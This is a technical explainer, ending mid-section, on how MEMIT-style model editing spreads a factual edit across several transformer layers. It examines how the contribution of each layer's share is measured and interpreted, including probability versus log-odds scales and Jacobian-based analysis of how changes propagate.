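# Measuring how edits spread across layers change a language model's output

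## What does it mean to spread an edit over several layers?

Model editing changes what a trained language model outputs about a particular fact by altering a small part of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Retraining a large model is expensive and facts keep going out of date, so researchers want a way to correct one fact, or ten thousand, and leave everything else alone. Some methods alter a single layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads the edit over several neighbouring layers, so that each carries part of the change. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing multi-layer methods mostly follow MEMIT's scheme.

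The MEMIT paper gives the example of a model that completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". If someone wants to change the completion to "baseball", then "basketball" is the original answer and "baseball" is the target answer. Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject (Michael Jordan), relation (plays the sport) and object (basketball). An edit replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation.

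### From the prompt to the answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. The model uses the last token's hidden state after the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. In the simplest sense, an edit succeeds if "baseball" ends up more probable than "basketball" as the next token.

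Each layer contains two modules. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP module, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Neither module overwrites the hidden state. Each computes a vector, and the model adds that vector to what is already there:

h^l = h^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

Here h^l is the hidden state after layer l, a^l is the attention output and m^l is the MLP output. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the hidden state after any layer L is the token's starting vector plus all the attention and MLP outputs up to L. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum, an edit can be divided among layers. To add a vector to it by layer 8, for example, we can add part at layer 4, part at layer 5, and so on. However, the modules in layers 5 to 8 take the altered sum as input, so their outputs change too.

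Editing methods change MLP modules on the view that these modules act as key-value memories. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In their account, the first weight matrix in an MLP module holds keys, which detect patterns in the input, and the second holds values, which push the output towards certain tokens. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and gave human annotators the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, another to phrases ending in a range of times. In the upper layers, the token a value promoted most matched the actual next word of its key's top fragment up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance, but in layers 1 to 10 the match rate was close to zero.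 MEMIT mostly edits fairly early layers, where this evidence about values is weakest.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second matrix of an MLP module, W_out, as a single linear memory. The key k is the whole vector of activations that enters W_out, and the value is the product W_out k, which is the module's output. Individual keys do not need to have a meaning. Editing a fact about Michael Jordan means changing W_out so that the key for "Michael Jordan" produces a different value, while the keys for everything else produce nearly the same values as before.

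The same paper introduced causal tracing, which is used to choose the layers to edit. The team ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts, such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the normal run and measured how much of the probability returned. In the middle of the network, this worked best at the subject's last token, where restoring the hidden state after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. MLP outputs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for 1.6. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure with 501 facts on GPT-J (6 billion parameters). They also froze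 the MLP modules at the subject's last token in the noisy condition, and chose to edit layers 3 to 8, where freezing made the largest difference. Other papers call these the "critical" or "decisive" layers. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) recounts researchers' disagreement over whether tracing results predict where edits work best.

Researchers have tended to reuse the same layers for newer models. Edits to Llama 3 8B usually change layers 4 to 8, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five layers for the newer Qwen3-8B.

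### The MEMIT algorithm

Everything in MEMIT happens at the last token of the subject, here "Jordan". Call the last edited layer L.

**Finding the target vector.** The algorithm leaves all weights as they are and adds an adjustable vector δ to the hidden state of "Jordan" after layer L. Gradient descent then adjusts δ, a little at a time, to make "baseball" as probable as possible:

z = h^L + δ, where δ minimises the average of −log P(baseball | prefix + prompt)

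The average is taken over several random prefixes placed before the prompt, so that the result does not depend on one particular context. On GPT-J the search takes 25 steps, and the length of δ is capped at three quarters of the length of the original hidden state. The search produces the target vector z, which makes the model give the target answer when placed at layer L. This vector is one of many solutions because different hidden states can lead to the same output, as Liu and colleagues note.

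**Measuring the gap.** So far the change exists only as an intervention during a run. The weights have to change so that the model arrives at z by itself. The distance still to cover is the gap vector, z − h^L, which at the outset is just δ. (Most papers call it the "residual", a name that invites confusion with the residual stream.)

**Taking a share.** Starting with the earliest edited layer, the algorithm divides the gap vector by the number of layers left to edit, including the current one:

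r^l = (z − h^L) / (L − l + 1)

The vector r^l is layer l's share of the edit, and this way of dividing the edit is called even spreading. The denominator as written is correct only when the edited layers are consecutive. *MetaKE* (2026) gives the general rule, which divides the remaining gap by the number of edited layers the algorithm has not yet processed.

**Changing the weights.** The layer's MLP module currently produces the value W_out k for "Jordan", and the edit asks for W_out k + r^l. Many edits usually go in together, and the module also has old associations to keep. MEMIT therefore looks for the matrix W that minimises a sum of squared errors over both groups:

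Σ_old ‖Wk − m‖² + Σ_new ‖Wk − m‖²

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, call the two parts preservation and memorisation. If one assumes that pre-training left W_out at the best fit for the old pairs, the old values drop out of the algebra, and the change to the weights is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The pieces do the following:

- K₁ contains the keys of the new facts, one column per edit. It determines which inputs trigger the change.
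- R contains the shares, again one column per edit. It determines what the change adds to the output.
- C₀ represents the old keys. Nobody has a list of everything a model stored in training, so MEMIT estimates C₀ from ordinary text, as λ times the average of kkᵀ over 100,000 samples. For GPT-2 XL, where a key has 6,400 entries, C₀ is a 6,400 by 6,400 matrix.
- The inverse reduces the change along directions that ordinary keys use heavily, where it would do the most collateral damage.

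The number λ sets how heavily the old associations are weighted relative to the new ones. The team used 15,000 on GPT-J. Higher values protected unrelated facts better but made the edits less successful.

It is worth working out what this formula does to a single edit, because the answer is a little surprising. With one key k and one share r, the change in the module's output is

Δk = r × s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

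Because s/(1 + s) is always below one, MEMIT's update never delivers the whole share, even before later layers alter its effect. A larger λ makes s smaller and the shortfall larger. ROME, the single-layer method that Meng, Bau and colleagues built on their tracing results, instead requires Wk to equal the new value exactly. MEMIT gives up that exactness so that its formula can handle thousands of edits at once.

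Changing the weights in layer 4 changes the inputs to layers 5 to 8 and the hidden state at layer L. The algorithm therefore runs the model again, collects new keys for the next layer, measures the remaining gap vector, and divides it by one less than the previous divisor. It repeats these steps until it has edited layer L. The target vector stays fixed throughout.

Even spreading computes one target vector per edit instead of a separate one at every edited layer, largely to save time. For 10,000 edits on GPT-J, computing the target vectors took about 6.5 hours, while all the weight updates together took about 0.9 hours. Optimising a change separately at each layer, which we can call a directly computed change, would repeat the slower step for every layer.

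### Five layers, a fifth each

Suppose the edited layers are 4 to 8 and every share reaches layer 8 intact. Layer 4 supplies 1/5 of the gap vector, leaving 4/5. Layer 5 supplies 1/4 of the remaining 4/5, which is again 1/5. Layer 6 supplies 1/3 of the remaining 3/5, layer 7 supplies 1/2 of the remaining 2/5, and layer 8 supplies all of the last 1/5. Each layer contributes the same amount because the divisor shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap.

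Now suppose that only half of each share arrives, still pointing in the right direction. One half is a made-up figure to illustrate what the reruns do. The table gives lengths as fractions of the original gap.

| Edited layer | Layers left | Gap before editing, all arrives | Share, all arrives | Gap before editing, half arrives | Share, half arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
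| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Left at the end | 0 | 0.00 | – | 0.25 | – |

The next measurement includes any shortfall from an early layer, which is then passed on to the later layers. Layer 8's share ends up more than twice as large as layer 4's, although the rule nominally divides the edit evenly. A quarter of the gap remains at the end because no layer comes after layer 8 to make up its shortfall.

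The equal fifths thus rest on assumptions, which Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, spell out in an appendix. Let δ now stand for the gap vector just before the edit at layer l, and let n be the number of layers left. Assume first that the weight update fits perfectly, so that the hidden state after layer l moves by exactly δ/n. The residual stream carries that movement forward to layer L. But the later attention and MLP modules have a new input, so their outputs change too, and the gap becomes

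new gap = ((n − 1)/n) δ + (old outputs of later modules − new outputs of later modules)

If the bracket is zero, the gap shrinks to (n − 1)/n of its original size, δ. The next layer supplies 1/(n − 1) of what remains, which is again δ/n. The same holds for each later layer, so every edited layer supplies δ/n, where n is the number of edited layers.

*DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two conditions, that the fit at each layer must be perfect and that each layer's change must reach the last layer without loss. It adds a third, that edits to other facts in the same batch must not interfere on the way. If all three hold, the hidden state at layer L equals the target vector. The first condition fails by construction, as the single-edit formula shows. The second has to be tested empirically, and *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (Li, Wang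 and colleagues, 2025) found that real shares are far from equal in their effect.

The divisors 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 produce equal fifths only if the algorithm measures the remaining gap again after every edit. Li and colleagues omit this step in their compact form of the rule, as do several other papers. Applied to the original gap, the same divisors give 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which add up to almost 2.3 times the gap. If an experimenter uses these fractions to edit one layer at a time on an otherwise unedited model, the change at layer 8 is five times as large as the change at layer 4.

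### Why spread at all

In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues only briefly explain why they spread the edit. They cite a 2020 observation by Chen Zhu and colleagues that models are more robust when edits change the weights less, and conclude that the change should be spread evenly over the layers that causal tracing picked out. Δ is proportional to R, so a layer that supplies a fifth of the gap needs a fifth of the weight change. If the five layers had identical keys and identical C₀, the total squared change would be 5 × (1/5)², or one fifth of what a single layer would need to close the whole gap. Real layers differ, so this is a rough guide to why spreading might disturb the model less.

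Liu and colleagues give a more practical reason. A single layer often cannot move the hidden state all the way to the target vector, because the preservation term limits the update. When the edit is spread over several layers, each one can close part of the remaining gap. In the made-up example above, editing layer 8 alone would have left half of the gap, while editing five layers left a quarter.

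Neither reason implies that the edit should be divided evenly. An equal split would be natural if the layers were interchangeable. Meng and colleagues conjectured something close to this in the earlier ROME paper, suggesting that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLP modules, partly because swapping the order of a transformer's layers had been found to change its behaviour rather little. But MEMIT does not depend on this conjecture. Gupta and colleagues stress that the least-squares formula and the spreading rule are separate, though earlier work had conflated them. One can use MEMIT's formula on a single layer, or spread a ROME edit over several. The equal split is a design choice, and one could replace it without changing the rest of the method.

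### Scoring an edit

Editing papers report three main scores. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, efficacy measures whether the edit works on the prompt used to make it, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Generalization measures whether it also works on paraphrases, such as a question about which sport Jordan plays professionally. Specificity measures whether other facts stay the same, so the model should still answer "basketball" when asked about Kobe Bryant's sport. Improving one score can lower another. A model that answered "baseball" to every question about sport would have perfect efficacy and generalization but no specificity. Papers therefore often combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

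Two datasets supply most of the test cases. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, which has 21,919 records, for the ROME paper. Each record specifies a false fact to which the model initially assigns a low probability. For example, one record changes the position of Percy Snow, an American football linebacker, to goaltender. A record typically includes two paraphrases and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about similar subjects, in this case other football players, whose positions the edit should not change. The dataset uses false facts because a weak edit would look like a strong one if the model already considered the target answer fairly likely.

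The older dataset, zsRE, consists of questions with real answers. Editing papers commonly use 10,000 of its records, each with one fact, a paraphrase and an unrelated fact. The unrelated fact can be about anything, so it is seldom close enough to the edited one for the edit to damage it. In the ROME paper's tests on GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact lowered specificity only from 24.2% to 23.2% on zsRE, but from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact. A good specificity score on zsRE is therefore weak evidence that an edit did no harm.

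MEMIT did well on both CounterFact and zsRE. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues measured 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% generalization and 73.7% specificity, compared with 15.2%, 17.7% and 83.5% for the unedited model. After 10,000 zsRE edits, efficacy was 96.7% and specificity was within half a point of its starting value.

The percentages measure different things on the two datasets. On zsRE, an edit succeeds only if the target answer is the model's most probable output. On CounterFact, the usual score counts an edit as a success if the target answer is more probable than the original one. For example, an edit from "basketball" to "baseball" passes if it leaves "baseball" at 2% and "basketball" at 1%. Some researchers, including Liu and colleagues in their work on sequential editing, apply the stricter rule to CounterFact as well, so scores from different papers may not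 be comparable even on the same dataset.

The ROME paper also reports the target answer's average lead in probability over the original answer. A method can pass on most prompts and still have a small average lead. MEND, which trains an auxiliary network to compute weight changes, put the target answer ahead on 65.4% of CounterFact paraphrases for GPT-2 XL, but the average lead was only 12.2 percentage points. ROME put it ahead on 96.4%, with an average lead of 62.7 points.

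## How much does each layer's share raise the probability of the target answer?

Efficacy, generalization and specificity are measured after all the edited layers have changed, so they don't show how much of the result comes from layer 4 and how much from layer 8. Li and colleagues applied each layer's share on its own and measured how much it raised the probability of the target answer. Shares in the earliest layers barely raised it. The team concluded that spreading the edit evenly gives those layers the wrong vector. They may be right, but the early shares were also much smaller than the late ones, and could have had as little effect even if they had pointed in exactly the right direction.

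### One layer at a time

The team's measure is the contribution score:

contribution score = P(target answer) after the edit − P(target answer) before the edit

If an edit raises the probability of "baseball" from 0.01 to 0.61, it scores 0.60. CounterFact's target answers start out improbable, so a perfect edit scores close to 1.

The edits in this experiment are simulated: no weights change. Li and colleagues run the model on the prompt, and when the run reaches the chosen layer, they replace the output of its MLP module at the subject's last token:

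new output = old output + share

Adding a layer's share to its module's output is the same as adding it to the hidden state after that layer, because the model adds every module's output to the residual stream. The later layers then run as usual and produce a probability for the target answer.

A real weight edit can fail because the share is a poor vector to add, or because the altered weights don't produce the share when the model processes the prompt. MEMIT always has the second problem to some degree, since its update delivers less than the whole share. The team avoids this problem at every layer by inserting the share directly, so a low score must come from the share itself or from what the later layers do with it.

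The experiment used the first 200 records of CounterFact and edited three models: Llama 3 8B at layers 4 to 8, GPT-2 XL at layers 13 to 17, and GPT-J at layers 3 to 8. The team tested each layer on an otherwise unaltered model and took every share from the original gap vector. The shares were therefore 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 in Llama 3 and GPT-2 XL, and started at 1/6 in GPT-J. Layer 8's score measures the effect of applying the whole gap vector at that layer alone, which is more than MEMIT normally applies there.

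For comparison, the team repeated MEMIT's search at every edited layer and tested the resulting directly computed changes in the same way.

### The results

At the last edited layer, the share scored close to 1.0 in all three models. At every other layer it scored below 0.7, and the score fell with each step away from the last layer. At the first edited layer it was below 0.1. The directly computed changes scored close to 1.0 at every layer.

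Some of these results were inevitable. Adding the whole gap vector at layer 8 moves the hidden state exactly to the target vector, which the search selected because it makes the target answer probable. The directly computed changes score high for the same reason, and their scores confirm that the search can succeed at any of these layers. The low scores of the early shares provide the new information about spreading.

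Li and colleagues made two further comparisons. The first measured the cosine similarity between the module's output with the share added and its output with the directly computed change added. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity fell with each layer farther from the last edited layer. Because the directly computed version scored so well, the team assumed it was optimal and interpreted the falling similarity as growing error.

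The second comparison used actual weight edits, made in a batch to one layer at a time. Edits based on directly computed changes had on average more than three times the efficacy of edits based on shares, and more than twice the generalization. They also raised consistency by more than 10%. Consistency measures how closely the model's free text about the subject resembles reference text that fits the target answer. Specificity hardly differed between the two kinds of edit and stayed near the unedited model's level, so the advantage of directly computed changes did not come from disturbing other facts more. The two kinds of change are identical at the last layer, so if the averages include that layer, the advantage at the other layers is larger than the averages show.

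The team concluded that shares lose a significant amount of information, then proposed a method that edits two layers with directly computed changes.

### Size and direction

The shares differ in both length and distance from where the search computed the vector, which weakens this conclusion. According to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), MEMIT's shares have the same direction at every edited layer, and only their length changes. Moving from layer 8 to layer 4 therefore puts the vector further from where it was computed and also shrinks it to a fifth of its length. A direction that works at layer 8 may well be wrong for layer 4, but the vector may also just be too short.

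An illustration shows how much shortness alone could explain. The numbers are invented. It uses log-odds, defined as log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, −5 means 0.7% and +5 means 99.3%. Suppose that the whole gap vector raises the log-odds of "baseball" from −5 to +5, and that a fraction of the vector produces the same fraction of the rise:

log-odds = −5 + 10 × fraction

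Suppose also that the vector works equally well at every layer, so that there is no error of direction at all.

| Layer | Share of the gap vector | Log-odds of target answer | Probability | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/5 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1/4 | −2.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 1/3 | −1.7 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1 | +5.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In both the invented and the real scores, the last is close to 1 and the others are below 0.7, falling steadily toward the first, which is below 0.1. GPT-J's first share of 1/6 would score 0.03. We should therefore expect the reported pattern even if distance did no harm.

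The scores fall so steeply because probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds. A small rise of x in the log-odds raises a probability p by about p(1 − p)x. At p = 0.5 that is a quarter of x, but at p = 0.007 it is less than a hundredth of x. When the target answer starts out very improbable, a layer's share therefore has to raise the log-odds a lot before the probability rises noticeably.

Research on steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, gives some support for assuming that log-odds rise in proportion to the vector's length. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the log-odds of a behaviour shift linearly with the size of the added vector. The paper tests this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with yes-or-no questions about whether the model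 would agree with a statement typical of some personality. Across different vector sizes and numbers of examples in the prompt, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar rule for a simplified model. Adding a vector at strength α multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, where M is larger for tokens that the vector favours. With only two possible answers, this makes the log-odds exactly linear in α.

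Neither result concerns target vectors. Bigelow and colleagues obtained their vectors mostly by averaging hidden states over contrasting sets of prompts, whereas MEMIT searches for a vector that produces one particular word. Log-odds could respond less regularly to a vector found by such a search.

The illustration also depends on the starting log-odds. If they had been −3 instead of −5, a share of 1/5 would have scored 0.15, which is higher than the scores Li and colleagues observed (below 0.1), and shortness alone would no longer explain those scores. Starting probabilities vary from fact to fact, and anyone who calculates contribution scores already has them, so plotting the scores against them would be an easy first check.

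Length also affects the cosine similarities, even though cosine similarity normally ignores it, because the team compared whole module outputs, each consisting of the original output plus a change. For example, the original output might have length 1 and the gap vector length 2, at right angles to it. If the directly computed change at every layer equals the gap vector, the shares point in exactly the right direction. Yet the similarity between the two altered outputs is 0.75 for a share of 1/5, 0.80 for 1/4, 0.87 for 1/3 and 0.95 for 1/2, and it reaches 1 only for the full vector. Conversely, if the original output is much longer than either change, the altered outputs will look alike even when the changes have nothing in common. Comparing the changes by themselves would avoid both problems.

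The weight edits have the same weakness, since at layer 4 they compare a fifth of one vector with the whole of another. Efficacy sharpens the contrast because it counts each edit as either a success or a failure. A share that raises "baseball" from far behind "basketball" to just behind it still counts as a failure. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that a pass-or-fail measure can make an important component look irrelevant because it was not enough by itself to cross the threshold. Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal activity during a run, which is similar to a simulated edit.

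The mathematics that Li and colleagues offer in support of their conclusion contains the missing length explicitly. They bound the difference between the weight change that a layer gets and the one it ought to get. Write R for the gap vectors of a batch, R* for the directly computed changes at the layer in question, and n for the divisor, which is 5 at layer 4. MEMIT's weight change is the layer's shares multiplied by a matrix Q that depends only on keys. One line of their proof then gives

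error ≤ (‖R* − R‖ + ((n − 1)/n) ‖R‖) ‖Q‖

The second term comes entirely from the division. At layer 4 it is four fifths of the gap's length, which is the part that the share lacks, and it would remain even if R* and R were identical. In the final theorem, the team replaces (n − 1)/n with the larger number n − 1, which makes the term at layer 4 four times the gap's length. The theorem is still true, but the bound now grows in proportion to distance, while the tighter version never exceeds one gap's length. The team acknowledges that a growing upper bound does not prove that the error grows.

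The first term, ‖R* − R‖, is more interesting because it compares the directly computed changes with the undivided gap vectors, so the division doesn't affect it. Li and colleagues found that this term increases with distance from the last layer. I think this is their best evidence that something besides the division is wrong with early shares, although two vectors can differ in length as well as direction, and the term reflects both.

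Liu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT and compared the direction of each layer's change with the direction in which the hidden state at layer 8 moved as a result. The cosine similarity was 0.72 for changes at layer 7, 0.54 at layer 6, 0.41 at layer 5 and 0.34 at layer 4. Dividing a vector by five does not change its direction, so the division is unlikely to have caused these low values. The later layers turn the early shares away from the gap vector. It is harder to say how much this lowers the probability of the target answer, because a hidden state that misses the target vector may still produce "baseball".

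### What the directly computed changes rule out

The directly computed changes serve as a control. Their scores are close to 1.0, so for nearly every fact, some vector added at layer 4 makes the target answer very likely. This rules out the possibility that nothing added at layer 4 could determine the answer, perhaps because the model has not yet gathered the information it needs. It also rules out the possibility that changing such an early module breaks the run.

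They do not show why the share fails there, because a directly computed change differs from a share in direction and in length. Separating the two takes four measurements at each layer, and Li and colleagues report two of them:

| Vector added at the first edited layer | Length of the share | Full length |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gap vector | below 0.1 | no score reported |
| Direction found by a search at that layer | no score reported | close to 1.0 |

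If shortness explained everything, the full gap vector would score close to 1 at the first layer, and a directly computed change cut to the share's length would score close to 0. If direction explained everything, the full gap vector would still score badly and the shortened change would still score well. The result will most likely fall somewhere in between. Liu and colleagues tried something close to the full gap vector when they removed the division from real weight edits, but that experiment is more relevant to why distance matters.

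Another possible test uses PMET, an earlier editing method that divides the gap vector by the square root of the number of remaining layers. Its five shares are 0.45, 0.50, 0.58, 0.71 and 1 times the gap vector. Under the illustration's assumptions, they would score 0.36, 0.49, 0.68, 0.88 and 0.99. If simulated edits with these larger shares still scored below 0.1 at the first layer, the main problem could not be that the shares are too short. Li and colleagues found that their two-layer method improved PMET only a little in most settings, and they suggest that square-root shares may preserve more of the edit. That fits an explanation based on length, but PMET also differs from MEMIT in other ways.

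Like target vectors, the directly computed changes are not unique, and Liu and colleagues add that vectors from separate searches at different layers may not be compatible with one another. So a share can differ from the directly computed change without being wrong. The cosine similarities therefore need a baseline. One could run the search twice at layer 4, with different random prefixes, and measure how similar the two results are. If they are no more similar to each other than either is to the share, the share's low similarity is very weak evidence that the share is wrong.

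### The choice of scale

Much of the difficulty comes from measuring the effect as a difference in probability. A model's last step gives every token a score called a logit, then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Adding 2 to the logit of "baseball", with all other logits unchanged, adds 2 to its log-odds, but the change in its probability depends on the starting point. The probability rises by 4 percentage points if the log-odds start at −5, and by 46 if they start at −1. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example, in which adding 2 raises the probability by either 1 or 40 points. They argue that logits are the more natural unit because each module adds a vector to the residual stream and the logits are roughly linear in that sum.

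The same invented edit gives quite different results on other scales. The table shows each share's effect as a percentage of the whole gap vector's effect.

| Share of the gap vector | Rise in probability | Rise in log-probability | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 4% | 39% | 20% |
| 1/4 | 7% | 49% | 25% |
| 1/3 | 15% | 63% | 33% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 86% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

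The first share appears to contribute almost nothing when measured in probability, and nearly twice its actual proportion when measured in log-probability. Log-probability behaves like log-odds while the answer is improbable but flattens as the probability approaches 1, so it understates the effect of the last part of the gap vector. Only log-odds recovers the proportions used in the example. With real data, if a share of 1/5 produced much less than 20% of the full rise in log-odds, that would suggest that distance weakens its effect.

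A closely related measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "baseball" minus the logit of "basketball", which Heimersheim and Nanda trust most when measures disagree. If a share raises only the logit of "baseball", the logit difference rises by the same amount as the log-odds. But a share can also raise the difference by lowering the logit of "basketball". A vector that merely garbled the model's information about Michael Jordan would make "basketball" less likely and so raise the difference, even if "baseball" became no more likely. The contribution score avoids this problem because it rises only when the target answer gains probability.

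*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, notes another advantage of probabilities: they are on the same scale from 0 to 1 for every model, while the absolute size of logits varies between models. A token's probability also depends on all the competing tokens, which matter for what the model will write. The contribution score is a sensible measure of whether a single share is enough to change the answer, but it is much less suitable for measuring how large a part each share plays.

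The contribution score can hide harm when the target answer starts with a low probability. In the illustration, "baseball" starts at 0.7%, so even a share that pushed strongly against it could score no lower than −0.007. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found this problem in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as one in which John and Mary go to the office and John gives a book to someone, where the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had identified two attention heads (subunits of an attention module) that make the correct answer less likely. When Zhang and Nanda started from altered prompts that gave the correct name an average probability of 0.03, the probability measure missed one of the two heads, while the logit difference detected both. When they altered the prompts so heavily that the probability fell to 0.0005,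 the probability measure missed both. CounterFact edits also start from answers with low probability, so an average score below 0.1 at the first edited layer could mean that the shares help a little on every fact, or that they help on some facts and do damage on others.

Probability is also insensitive to large logit changes near 100%. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22, even though the probability rises by less than one percentage point. If the directly computed change reached 99% at layer 4 and 99.9999% at layer 8, both layers would score close to 1.0. The team's result shows that every edited layer can be made to produce the target answer, but not that they all do so equally strongly.

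The choice of scale has changed conclusions in practice about factual recall in GPT-2 XL, one of the three models that Li and colleagues tested. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and compared the effect at the subject's last token with the effect at its middle tokens. With one way of altering the prompt, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. With random noise, as in causal tracing, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the choice of measure even changed which tokens had the larger effect.

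Averages over facts can also hide differences between them. A mean score of 0.5 at layer 7 could come from 200 facts that each reach a probability of about one half, or from 100 facts that the layer's share edits perfectly and 100 that it leaves untouched. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures a steering vector's effect as the change in logit difference, and also reports the fraction of prompts on which that change is negative. Reporting both numbers for each edited layer would show whether early shares are weak but helpful, or whether they often push the model away from the target answer.

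## Why does a layer's share lose its effect with distance?

A vector added to the hidden state after layer 4 changes before it reaches layer 8, because the modules in between respond to it. Liu and colleagues worked out when the change that arrives still points towards the target vector, and measured how much of the gap each edited layer closes. Their figures also make it possible to separate the effect of distance from two other losses, one of which occurs even at layer 8.

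### How a change travels

Suppose someone changes one entry of the hidden state after layer 4 by a tiny amount. Every entry of the hidden state after layer 8 then changes slightly too. The Jacobian J is the grid of numbers that records these rates. The number in row i and column j is how fast entry i at layer 8 changes per unit of change in entry j at layer 4. For a small change d at layer 4,

change arriving at layer 8 = J d

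Each edited layer has its own Jacobian, and the numbers in it depend on the prompt. At layer 8 itself there is nothing to travel through, so J is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is. For the earlier layers, the residual stream gives J a simple form:

J = I + B

The I stands for the change that the stream carries forward, and B for the responses of the modules in between.

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it becomes less accurate as d grows. On GPT-J, MEMIT allows the gap vector to be up to three quarters as long as the hidden state, which is not small. The approximation is safer at a fifth of that length.

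### When a share still helps

Even spreading gives each layer a share that points along the current gap vector. Ideally, the change that arrives at layer 8 points the same way.

**Theorem 1.** For any positive number β, the arriving change equals βd if and only if d is an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue β.

The proof is short because the arriving change is Jd, and Jd = βd is the definition of an eigenvector. The theorem is useful because it shows how much we assume when we spread an edit evenly. The gap vector depends on the target answer, on the layers after layer 8, which shaped the search for the target vector, and on the layers that produced the current hidden state. J depends only on the layers between the edit and layer 8. Given these different origins, Liu and colleagues see no reason why the gap vector should be an eigenvector of J.

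An edit can make progress even if the change that arrives doesn't point exactly along the gap vector, as long as the angle between them is less than 90° (a positive cosine).

**Theorem 2.** Let S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 be the symmetric part of J. If S is positive definite, meaning xᵀSx > 0 for every nonzero vector x, then the cosine between d and Jd is positive.

To prove this, we can write J = S + A, where A = (J − Jᵀ)/2. Transposing A changes its sign, so transposing dᵀAd does too. But dᵀAd is a single number, which equals its own transpose, so it must be zero. Therefore dᵀJd = dᵀSd, which is positive by assumption, and the cosine is positive because it has the same sign as dᵀJd.

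A rotation in two dimensions can meet one of the two conditions and fail the other. If J rotates every vector by 70°, it has no real eigenvectors, so no share can satisfy the first theorem's condition. But its symmetric part is cos 70° ≈ 0.34 times the identity, which is positive definite, so every share still helps a little. If the angle is greater than 90°, the symmetric part is negative definite and every share does harm.

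The eigenvalues of S also limit how much of the share stays in its original direction. The part of Jd that lies along d, as a fraction of d's length, is between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S. If the smallest eigenvalue were 0.5, at least half of every share would stay in its original direction, whatever the later modules added at right angles to it. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* applies the same bound to a different matrix, which relates a fact's key in one language to its key in another.

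S is not guaranteed to be positive definite in a real model. Liu and colleagues argue that it usually is, because training and weight decay favour smooth networks that seldom reverse a change, and they expect the condition to fail more often as more layers lie in between. A simpler reason is that J = I + B, and adding the identity raises every eigenvalue of the symmetric part by one. S therefore stays positive definite unless the later modules oppose a change at its full strength. The condition is also stronger than an edit needs, because it covers every direction and an edit uses only one, so finding positive cosines does not establish that S is positive definite.

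### The measurements

The team also measured the remaining gap for the 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B that gave low cosines for the early layers. The remaining gap is the length of the gap vector left after editing a layer, as a fraction of its original length. They then repeated the experiment twice, once requiring every layer to supply the whole remaining gap vector instead of a share of it, and once editing only layer 8.

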